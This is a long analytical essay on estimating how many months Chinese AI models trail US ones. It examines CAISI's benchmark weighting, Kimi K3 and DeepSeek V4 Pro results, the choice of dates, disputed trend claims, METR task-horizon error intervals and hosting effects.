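The mathematics and science benchmarks hardly separate these models. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 tied on PUMaC. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is about one problem. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. It was far behind on CTF-Archive, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench.

In a one-parameter model, an AI model's ability score depends only on how many tasks it solves, regardless of which ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, calls this the sufficiency of sum scores. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field, so the total that determines ability is weighted. Averaging the benchmark percentages with different weights gives a rough idea of how those weights would have changed the result.

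| Weights | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fields equally (CAISI's choice) | 63.1% | 70.7% | 83.1% |
| Nine benchmarks equally | 72.1% | 76.9% | 86.6% |
| Mathematics and science only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 92.9% |
| The two held-out tests only | 45.0% | 61.5% | 78.5% |

With CAISI's weights, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 20 percentage points, about 18 of which come from CTF-Archive, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. CTF-Archive and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their field, so each counts three times as much as any one mathematics test. Weighting all nine benchmarks equally reduces the gap to 14 points. On mathematics and science alone, V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6, which came out 2.6 months earlier.

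These gaps are in score, though, not time. In cyber, V4 Pro was 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive, but UK AISI put its lag on narrow cyber tasks at only 5 months. CAISI's table doesn't include GPT-5, so readers can't tell from it how much each test contributed to the 8-month estimate.

Giving each model a single ability score also means assuming that the stronger model is more likely to succeed at every task. The formula implies that Opus 4.6 should have beaten V4 Pro on all nine tests, but it lost on four. V4 Pro's score of 800 therefore averages uneven strengths, and someone who needs a model for mathematics would want to weight the tests differently.

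Researchers have also questioned whether exam statistics should be used on AI models at all. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers than the human exams for which statisticians developed these tools. CAISI's fit used only 35 models.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a related approach, in which the ECI estimates each benchmark's properties from the data. scaling01 explains that one of these properties is a slope that reflects how well the benchmark distinguishes between models of similar ability. This approach reduces the need to set weights by hand, but someone still has to choose which benchmarks to include.

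### The benchmarks DeepSeek chose

*DeepSeek-V4* compares V4 Pro with rival models on 22 benchmarks, 21 of which include a score for Opus 4.6. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on 8 of these and lower on 13, including three where the gap was 0.3 percentage points or less. CAISI concluded that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Those two models were 2.6 and 1.6 months old at the time, hence the estimated lag of about 2 months.

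DeepSeek's own estimate of a 3 to 6 month lag applies to reasoning benchmarks, on which V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper reports weaker results on agent work, in which a model uses tools to complete a task. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4 Pro approached the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which was 5 months old, so its lag there was at least 5 months.

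In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire drops the estimate's qualification and applies the 3 to 6 months to V4 Pro as a whole. He calls it broadly consistent with a US lead of roughly seven months, although seven is outside the range.

The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the whole difference between the 2-month and 8-month estimates. Both suites include GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond in both. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's table lists 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, but CAISI measured 74% and 79%. CAISI says that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and computing budgets. Those differences seem to have lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's.

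### Objections to CAISI's suite

CAISI is an agency of the US government, one of the two sides in this competition, and outsiders can't check all of its results. The ARC Prize Foundation could repeat the ARC-AGI-2 test, but only CAISI has the PortBench tasks. Keeping those tasks secret prevents models from training on them, but it also means DeepSeek can't look for a faulty task or an unfair scoring rule.

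CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not select tests based on results. That rules out dropping a test because V4 Pro did well on it, but it doesn't show that the five fields, or their equal weights, are a neutral choice. The commitment also doesn't cover every chart in the evaluation, because one shows only tests on which V4 Pro trails the US models. But CAISI did publish results that favour DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the US model CAISI chose for its price comparison.

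When CAISI assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the 15 benchmarks behind the overall score no longer included ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning, and CAISI had added ExploitBench to the cyber tests. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5, the model that V4 Pro matched. Yet the two Chinese models scored within about 2 percentage points of each other on the seven non-cyber tests that both took.

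The difference between the two matches therefore probably comes from the cyber results, the changed benchmark suite, or both. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on CTF-Archive and V4 Pro scored 32%. The 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI inferred V4 Pro's score on the full test from its results on a subset of the tasks.

### Seventeen benchmarks compared

A 2026 analysis from WeirdML, a private test of unusual machine-learning coding tasks, compared public and private benchmarks using about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on the 8 private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the 9 public ones. Restricting the open models to Chinese ones made little difference from July 2024 onwards, but before that Chinese models were notably further behind than open models as a whole.

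The study calculated backward-looking lags by measuring how long Chinese models took to reach score thresholds that US models had already passed. The thresholds were usually 5 percentage points apart. DeepSeek-R1, for example, passed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview, while Kimi K2 Thinking's lag averaged 9.2 months.

This rule tends to give a longer lag than matching a single model does, because it includes older levels. V4 Pro's 46% on ARC-AGI-2, which is not in the study, illustrates this. At the highest thresholds V4 Pro passed, the lag would be about 5 months, because closed models first reached them in November 2025. At lower thresholds it would be 8 to 9 months. V4 Pro's lag at its own level on this test is thus fairly short, even though it scored 33 percentage points below GPT-5.5.

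The study's estimate of 8 to 10 months therefore agrees with CAISI's 8 partly by luck. The difference between the study's estimates on public and private benchmarks is more informative, because the study applied the same rule to both.

The authors chose which data points to include partly by judgement. Few benchmarks test every important model, so the authors left out a data point if a missing model would probably have changed the wait significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first decision in each case. The authors overruled some of its decisions, always to include a data point, and published the reasons and the code.

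According to the paper, a single independent evaluator ran all the models under the same conditions for 3 of the 9 public benchmarks and 3 of the 8 private ones. Four of the public benchmarks rely largely on developers' own figures or user-submitted results. The private benchmarks include two versions of FrontierMath and two of ARC-AGI, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Benchmarks also usually test more closed models than open ones, which can lengthen the measured lag, according to the paper.

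### Why private benchmarks show a longer lag

WeirdML suggests that developers of open models may not fully remove public test questions from their training data, or may tune their models to well-known tests. CAISI's results on two software tests seem to fit this explanation. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench, which is not public.

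However, the two US models also score close together on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 by only 2 points, compared with 18 on PortBench. Strong models may have little room left to improve on SWE-bench Verified, in which case V4 Pro's small deficit would be weak evidence about its training. V4 Pro trails badly on CTF-Archive, which CAISI also describes as public.

Private benchmarks may also test different skills from public ones. In the study, reasoning had the longest lag of any category, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private. The data can't show whether open models trail on them because the tasks are private or because the models are worse at that kind of reasoning.

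Another possible cause is faulty hosting by outside companies, which would lower the models' scores. METR runs Chinese models through such companies, and other testers with private tasks may too. Outside hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled. CAISI also checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score.

Some developers have more access to private benchmark tasks than others. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and the ARC-AGI tasks pass through closed developers' servers whenever someone tests their models. If this raised closed models' scores, they would have reached each threshold earlier, and the estimated lag would be too long.

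Developers' self-reported scores could have the opposite effect on public benchmarks. If the developers of open models choose generous test conditions, their models will seem to pass a threshold sooner than in an independent test, even if the models were never trained on the questions.

Some tuning to public tests is likely, but there is no good estimate of how much of the roughly four-month difference it explains. WeirdML speculates that open models trail by even more on real work, because large closed developers have more customers to learn from and focus less on benchmark scores.

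### Kimi K3's launch

Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 led to much shorter estimates of the lag. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* says the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models tested. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. When K3 launched, GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for a week, Fable 5 for 37 days and Opus 4.8 for 49 days.

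Press reports made stronger claims than Moonshot had. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had caught up with models that defined the US frontier "just weeks ago". Its main evidence was Arena's rankings, which are based on people's preferences between models' answers. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline. It cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

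Among the benchmarks Moonshot selected, scaling01 counted 12 for vision, 12 for agent work, 8 for coding and 3 for knowledge and reasoning. There were none for cybersecurity or for working with very long documents, and no serious mathematics tests. Test conditions also varied, since Moonshot used one of three agent programs depending on the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

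The table compares the lag on Moonshot's benchmarks with results from other testers. Lags are measured from the release dates of the US models just above and below K3, where both are known.

| Evidence | K3's position | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's 35 benchmarks | Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| AA-Briefcase (held out) | Second to Fable 5 | 1.2 |
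| ECI (preliminary) | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| FrontierMath (held out) | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 |

The Artificial Analysis index is independent of Moonshot, yet it gives the same lag as Moonshot's own benchmarks. One reason may be that agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight, and Moonshot's selection also favoured coding and agent work. The ECI covers a wider range of skills and gives a lag about three times as long. (scaling01 calculated K3's ECI score partly from Moonshot's own results, so it isn't fully independent.)

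K3 did worst in mathematics. It scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some US models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. UK AISI and CAISI also found K3 well below the leading US models on cyber tasks.

Keeping test tasks private doesn't explain this pattern. AA-Briefcase tests long office tasks, such as producing spreadsheets from thousands of files, and all of them are private. K3 scored 1,543 points and Fable 5 scored 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). K3 was therefore about five weeks behind on this held-out benchmark and more than seven months behind on another.

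K3's estimated lag depended more on the type of work than on whether the tasks were public. A lag of weeks fairly described its coding and office work, but not its mathematics or its overall abilities. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the overall lag at no less than four months and most likely about six, close to the ECI result.

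## Choosing the dates: release, evaluation and the direction of the trend

Every lag measured against a matched model is the time between two dates, and most models have several to choose from. The date could be when training ends, when staff start using the model, when the company announces it, or when outsiders get access. For an open-weight model, it could also be when the company puts the weights online, which is sometimes later. Other options are the day evaluators test the model and the day they publish the result.

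### How far apart the dates are

| Model | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training | Release, 14 March 2023 | 218 |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | Release, 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Release, 26 December 2024 | Addition to METR's page, 27 June 2025 | 183 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First use by Anthropic staff, 24 February 2026 | Launch to selected organisations, 7 April | 42 |
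| Claude Mythos Preview | Launch, 7 April 2026 | Addition to METR's page, 8 May | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | Announcement and first access, 16 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's deadline for the weights, 27 July | 11 |

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives the 218 days for GPT-4. Both dates for o3 are in Epoch AI's table of models. scaling01 took the February date for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, but wasn't certain that staff were using the version Anthropic launched in April.

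The choice of date matters most for o3 because Kimi K2 Thinking is matched to it. Counting from o3's announcement in December instead of its release in April lengthens Kimi K2 Thinking's lag from 6.7 to 10.6 months. The announcement is closer to when OpenAI could build such a model, and the release is when customers could use it. OpenAI may also have changed the model in between, in which case METR's 94-minute figure applies only to the April version.

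The date used to calculate a lag has to be that of the version the evaluator tested. The "publication date" in Epoch AI's table is sometimes that of the first model with the same name. For example, the table dates an April 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen Plus to February 2024, almost 15 months too early. DeepSeek V4 Pro raises a similar problem because its April 2026 release was a preview, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). CAISI's estimate of an 8-month lag is for that preview. Combining the preview's score with the date of a later, finished version would overstate the lag if DeepSeek had improved the model in the meantime.

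Kimi K3's lag is short enough on some measures for an 11-day delay to matter. K3 matched Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and came out 37 days after it. Counting to the deadline for releasing K3's weights makes the gap 48 days, which raises the lag from 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, the same 11 days raise the lag only from 4.4 to 4.7 months.

Which of these two dates to use depends on the question. For someone who only wants to use K3, the launch date is the relevant one, because Moonshot AI offered the model on its own website from the first day. A defender worried about attackers removing a model's safeguards should count to the release of the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held back that model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, so the two dates differ for GLM-5.3 as well.

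A model can also become unavailable. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic suspended it. The suspension changes the gap in points between GLM-5.2 and the best US model a customer could use on GLM-5.2's release date. It doesn't change GLM-5.2's backward-looking lag, because the model it matched was an older one.

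### Three gaps in 18 days

The doubling-time rule, which converts a ratio of horizons into months, needs a date to determine which US model counts as the leader. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 6 November 2025 with a horizon of 58 minutes, and the US record on TH1.0 changed twice before the end of the month. The table uses METR's doubling time since 2023, which is 165 days.

| Date | US leader | Leader's horizon (minutes) | Doublings above Kimi K2 Thinking | Gap (months) | Gap with the leader's age added (months) |
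|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | GPT-5 | 138 | 1.25 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| 19 November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 | 1.58 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 2.32 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

The gap grew by almost six months in 18 days, although Kimi K2 Thinking hadn't changed. A backward-looking lag grows by only one day each day between Chinese releases, so China's lag, measured from o3's release, rose from 6.7 months on 6 November to 7.3 on 24 November.

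The doubling-time rule gives a much larger increase because it converts every improvement into months at the usual rate, however long the improvement actually took. Opus 4.5's horizon is 0.74 doublings longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, so the rule counts four months of progress between them, even though the two models came out five days apart.

Adding the leader's age, which gave a better estimate for GPT-5, doesn't help here. With the age added, the gap falls by more than a month when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes out, because the new leader's age is zero. Five days later, the gap rises by four months. A shorter doubling time makes these jumps smaller but doesn't remove them.

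Readers of METR's page saw a different sequence. METR added Kimi K2 Thinking on 19 November, the same day as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the page never showed Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5 as the leader. METR didn't add Opus 4.5 until 19 December. For a month, the page therefore implied a gap of about 8.6 months, and then 12.6. (It was slightly less on the first day, because METR's original figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, as Aigazine reported. That gives 8.0 months.)

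METR can publish a result on launch day if it has access to the model beforehand. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, but METR added o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its page on the days OpenAI released them. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also draws on information from OpenAI about how it trained the model. DeepSeek-V3 took six months to appear on the page, but two US models were also delayed, Gemini 3 Pro by 77 days and GPT-5.2 by 55. Dating models by when they appear on METR's page could therefore make the lag look either too long or too short.

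The best date for the calculation is the day the Chinese model was released. A result published later should be recorded under the model's release date, and the Chinese model should be compared with the US model that was leading on that day.

### When an old tracker looks current

Kimi K2 Thinking is still the latest Chinese model on METR's page, which makes the page easy to misread. If a reader assumes it is the best current Chinese model, China's apparent lag grows every day. Counted from o3's release, that lag was 6.7 months on 6 November 2025, 12.7 months on 8 May 2026 and 16.5 months at the end of August.

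The doubling-time rule gives an even worse result. On 8 May 2026, METR added Mythos Preview with a horizon at or above its 16-hour limit. Sixteen hours is just over four doublings above Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes, so at 165 days per doubling the gap would be at least 22 months. But 22 months earlier, in July 2024, the US record on TH1.0 was 19 minutes, a third of Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon. Comparing a TH1.0 figure with a TH1.1 figure makes this error larger, but most of it comes from comparing a model from November with one from April.

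The real lag can also grow between Chinese releases. According to The Korea Times, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. GLM-5.3, released in August, only tied with K3 on Artificial Analysis's index. If no other Chinese model had passed them, China's lag, measured from Fable 5's release, had grown from 1.2 months to 3.3 by 16 September.

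Unlike METR, Artificial Analysis had tested the newer Chinese models. A growing lag on a tracker is so informative only if the tracker includes recent models from both countries. Anyone who bases a figure on METR's page should state that the page's Chinese data end in November 2025.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Release dates don't show how long a company had a model before it let anyone else use it. Measuring from the end of training instead gives:

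lag by end of training = lag by release + US delay − Chinese delay

A model's release delay is the time between the end of its training and its release. If US and Chinese companies have equal delays, the lag is the same whether it is measured by release dates or by the dates training ended. If US companies wait longer, release dates understate the lag.

scaling01 thinks this is happening. OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back their most capable models when Kimi K3 came out, he argues, because they were unsure whether the law would let them release models with such strong cyber and weapons-related abilities. He also estimates that the more thorough safety testing at US companies could add another month to the lag. The new US models that pushed K3 down to ninth place within two months are consistent with this, but their release dates don't show how many of them already existed in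 July.

Cloutier and colleagues reply that earlier models were also delayed. GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended. They assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, only 114 days before the release of Fable 5. If Chinese delays had stayed the same, measuring from the end of training instead of from release would add 3.4 months more to the lag behind GPT-4 than to the lag behind Fable 5. Release dates would then understate the early gap by more than the recent one, and the true gap would have shrunk faster than it appears from those dates.

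This comparison is weak, though, because it has only two US models and the date for Mythos is an assumption. scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model trained from Mythos Preview, in which case part of the 114 days may have gone into building Fable 5. The delay is about 51 days if counted only to the launch of Mythos Preview in April. Nobody in this debate says when any Chinese model finished training, so the Chinese delay is unknown.

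The start date also affects forecasts. scaling01 forecasts that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch. The gap is 12.4 months if counted from the day Anthropic's staff began using the model, and less than nine months if counted from June, when the general public got Fable 5.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Published trends point in both directions.

| Source | What it compares | Earlier lag (months) | Later lag (months) | Apparent trend |
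|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open and closed models on cyber tasks | 6 to 10 (models from January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 (two models from April and June 2026) | Shrinking |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open models and the first closed model of an "era" | 8.5 (from September 2024) | 4.8 (from November 2025) | Shrinking |
| CAISI | One Chinese model and the US frontier on broad tests | 8 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 6 (GLM-5.2) | Shrinking |
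| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on the ECI | 3 (2023 to October 2025) | 4 (January to May 2026) | Growing slightly |
| The 17-benchmark study | Open and closed models | Smallest around January 2025 | 8 to 10 on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones | Growing |

Some of these trends compare figures from different methods. Epoch AI changed its rule between the two estimates, and CAISI changed its set of benchmarks before it tested GLM-5.2, so neither pair is good evidence of a trend. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the date assigned to each gap, the starting point and the subject.

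#### The date assigned to each gap

A chart can plot a completed wait at the date of the US release that began it or the Chinese release that ended it, and this choice can reverse the trend. The table groups some of METR's TH1.0 results by each date, counting each minute of task horizon as one level.

| Grouped by | Model | Levels matched | Average wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese release | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 19 to 32 minutes | 7.5 |
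| Chinese release | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 33 to 58 minutes | 9.2 |
| US release | o1 (December 2024) | 31 to 41 minutes | 10.1 |
| US release | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 42 to 56 minutes | 8.4 |
| US release | o3 (April 2025) | 57 and 58 minutes | 6.7 |

The lag grows from 7.5 to 9.2 months when ordered by Chinese release date, but shrinks from 10.1 to 6.7 months when ordered by US release date. The shrinkage is an illusion caused by leaving out levels that Chinese models have not matched, since o3's average omits 36 of the 38 levels it was first to reach.

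The 17-benchmark study dates each gap by the open model's release, and UK AISI groups its lags the same way. They still disagree about the trend, so the choice of date can't explain the difference. The choice matters more for Cloutier and colleagues, who count from a US release.

#### The starting point

A trend that starts in 2023 will almost certainly show the lag shrinking. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, and the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted little more than three months. Starting the trend in January 2025 is likely to show the lag growing, because the gap was unusually small when DeepSeek-R1 was released that month.

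On the ECI, the first-to-cross lag averaged 7.0 months in early 2026. That is slightly lower than the average for the earlier period if that period starts in May 2024 (7.3 months), but about 50% higher if it starts in September 2024 (4.7 months).

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) instead of using a single starting point. For each era, they measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model on a set of benchmarks from that era. They conclude that this lag halves with every era.

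The halving pattern rests on only three eras, so choosing a different model to open the latest one is enough to break it. The authors chose Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. But OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than three weeks after Opus 4.5, and it scored higher on the authors' own tests. GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2, which is less than a third below the reasoning era's 8.5 months.

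#### The subject

The 8.5-month lag for the reasoning era is the time from o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1-0528. The lag behind o1-preview varies widely by test. DeepSeek-R1 matched it after 4.3 months on several of the 17 benchmarks and on METR's autonomy tasks. On WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks, open models still hadn't caught up after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025). If the reasoning era's lag was 4.3 months, the 4.8 months for Opus 4.5 is not an improvement.

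One author can get opposite trends on the same day by using different indexes. In scaling01's projections, Chinese models overtake US models on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never catch up on the ECI. He thinks the Artificial Analysis index is easier to train for because developers can see what it tests. Kimi K3 doesn't resolve the difference, since its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend, as thezvi points out.

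UK AISI's estimate that the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months applies only to cybersecurity. The drop is clearer on the short tasks, where both Chinese models trail by less than 6 months, than on the simulated attack, where neither does. UK AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

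Press reports have left out these limits. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents the cyber result as evidence about AI in general. It quotes a technology executive who says the gap is "collapsing exponentially" because what took 10 months now takes four. He compares the longest lag in the old range with the shortest in the new one, while the midpoints of the two ranges are 8 and 5.5 months.

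Tom's Hardware made the opposite mistake in November 2026. Its article on a widening gap starts with Mozilla's estimate of three to six months, then cites Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a "gap in intelligence". Mozilla's figure is based on METR's task horizons and Epoch AI's on its own cyber index, so the increase may come entirely from measuring different things. The nine months in the headline is a forecast of how large the gap might become with tighter export controls and better protection against distillation.

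Charts can mislead in the same way. A news aggregator posted CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro under a headline about a widening gap, though CAISI's main finding is a single lag estimate of about 8 months. The chart shows scores, and a gap in points can widen while the lag in months stays the same. For example, if Chinese models stay six months behind while the frontier's progress speeds up from 10 to 20 points a month, the gap grows from 60 points to 120.

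Chinese models are closer to the frontier than they were in early 2024, when they had not yet matched GPT-4. Judging by both the 17 benchmarks and the first-to-cross figures on the ECI, the general lag has probably grown somewhat since DeepSeek-R1, and there is no good evidence that it has shrunk. Short cyber tasks are the best-supported exception, at least up to June 2026.

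## Running conditions and statistical error

The lags so far were calculated as if most scores were exact. But Kimi K2 Thinking's 58-minute time horizon has a wide margin of error, as do the US horizons on either side of it. The way an evaluator runs a model can also lower its score, and several of the known risks of this mainly affect open-weight models.

### From minutes to months

METR publishes a 95% interval with each horizon. The table shows four of them from TH1.0.

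| US model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 28 to 94 |
| o3 | 94 | 48 to 165 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68 to 281 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 |

METR's list of TH1.0 intervals doesn't include Kimi K2 Thinking, so its range has to be estimated. In a post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimates that the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction, which fits the first three rows of the table. Applying that error to Kimi K2 Thinking gives a range of 29 to 116 minutes.

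The lag varies widely across this range because the matched US model changes. At 29 minutes, the first US model to equal or exceed Kimi K2 Thinking is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag is 12.5 months. At 116 minutes, it is GPT-5, and the lag is 3.0 months. The first-to-cross figure of 6.7 months falls between these two lags.

The number of months that a factor-of-two error corresponds to depends on how fast the frontier was moving. US models took 5.3 months to go from 58 minutes to 138 minutes, which is 1.25 doublings. At that pace, a factor-of-two error corresponds to 4.2 months.

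The range of 3.0 to 12.5 months is not a proper interval for the lag. Including the uncertainty in the US horizons would widen it, and accounting for the errors that Kimi K2 Thinking shares with the US models would narrow it.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, a form of resampling. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from within those families and runs from within those tasks, and fits the curve to the resulting sample. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times to get the error on their trend. For a single model, the interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

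Most of the spread in the horizon estimates comes from the choice of tasks. Two tasks that take a person an hour can differ widely in difficulty for an AI model, and a sample with many easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe the errors as highly correlated between models. But METR resamples each model separately, so its intervals include all of this shared error and don't show how much of it would cancel when models are compared.

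The error in the gap between two models depends on the correlation r between their errors:

error in the gap = √(e1² + e2² − 2 × r × e1 × e2)

Here e1 and e2 are the two models' errors, measured in doublings. The table applies the formula to o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two US models on either side of Kimi K2 Thinking. The last column gives the estimated error in Kimi K2 Thinking's lag, assuming a factor-of-two error for both Kimi and the US model at its level, and 4.2 months per doubling.

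| Correlation of errors | 95% interval for o3's horizon divided by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's | Error in Kimi K2 Thinking's lag, in each direction (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 to 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 to 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.73 | 1.1 to 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 to 2.2 | 1.9 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be stronger than o3 if the two models' errors are unrelated, but this is unlikely if the errors have a correlation of 0.73. The models' separate intervals overlap by the same amount in both cases.

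The true correlation between the errors in different models' horizons is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models complete, but that is a different measure. METR says that errors in comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller" than the errors for single models, which by the formula implies a correlation just above 0.5. For correlations between those two values, Kimi K2 Thinking's lag has an error of 3 to 4 months in each direction. Its interpolated lag is 8.3 months, so the range is roughly 5 to 11 months with the smaller error and 4 to 12 with the larger.

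METR's test can separate two models even when their intervals overlap. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* argues that the test can't distinguish GPT-4 from the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet because their intervals overlap substantially. But their horizons on TH1.0 are 5.4 and 19 minutes. Even if each had an independent error of a factor of two, the 95% interval for the ratio between them would run from 1.3 to 9.4, which excludes equal horizons. The post's claim that the measure is too noisy to show trends over a few months is better supported.

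When METR changed its software from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran o3 on the TH1.0 tasks with both, and the intervals for the two runs overlapped almost entirely. But when METR compared the scores task by task with a paired t-test, which removes differences in task difficulty, it found that o3 had done significantly better in Vivaria.

### An interval for the lag itself

Paired resampling would do for the lag what the t-test did for the software. The procedure has four steps:

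1. Draw one set of task families and tasks, and use it for Kimi K2 Thinking and every US model.
2. Draw runs separately for each model, because luck within a run is not shared.
3. Fit all the curves again, rebuild the US record and find the first US model at or above Kimi K2 Thinking.
4. Note the lag in days, and repeat the whole procedure thousands of times.

The interval would be the middle 95% of the resampled lags. Under first-to-cross, the lag would jump from 8.4 months to 6.7 and then to 3.9, with no values in between, so it would help to report how often each US model was the match. Interpolation would give a smoother spread. The lag would be zero in any resample where Kimi K2 Thinking beat every earlier US model.

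Nobody seems to have published such an interval for a Chinese model's task horizon. The calculation needs no new test runs, because METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, and louismegatron has already used the TH1.0 data to compare Kimi K2 Thinking with US models. On other measures, Epoch AI gave an interval with its October 2025 estimate for open-weight models, while CAISI gives error margins for its scores but not for its 8-month lag.

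Pairing can't make up for a shortage of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* warns against drawing any conclusion about the US and China from so few tasks of one to four hours. It notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but on none of two to four hours, so its horizon of about an hour is a compromise between the two results. The warning is too sweeping for large gaps, such as the one between Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5, but it is fair for Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which a paired interval probably wouldn't separate.

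The resampling also treats every task's length as known. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors are large, but all the models are tested on the same mislabelled tasks, so much of the effect should cancel out in comparisons between models of similar ability.

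### Hosting

Errors that affect only the Chinese or only the US models don't cancel when the two are compared, and hosting is their most likely source. METR, which needs a host that keeps no data, ran Kimi K2 Thinking through an outside company, Novita AI. A model can perform slightly worse on an outside host than on its developer's own service, for instance if the host stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory. Comparing several hosts can expose a large fault, but a small one is hard to detect.

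Only a large hosting fault would change Kimi K2 Thinking's first-to-cross lag. Its match stays o3 unless its true horizon is above 94 minutes, which would mean that hosting on Novita AI had lowered its measured horizon by at least 38%. In that case, the match would be Grok 4 and the lag would fall to 3.9 months.

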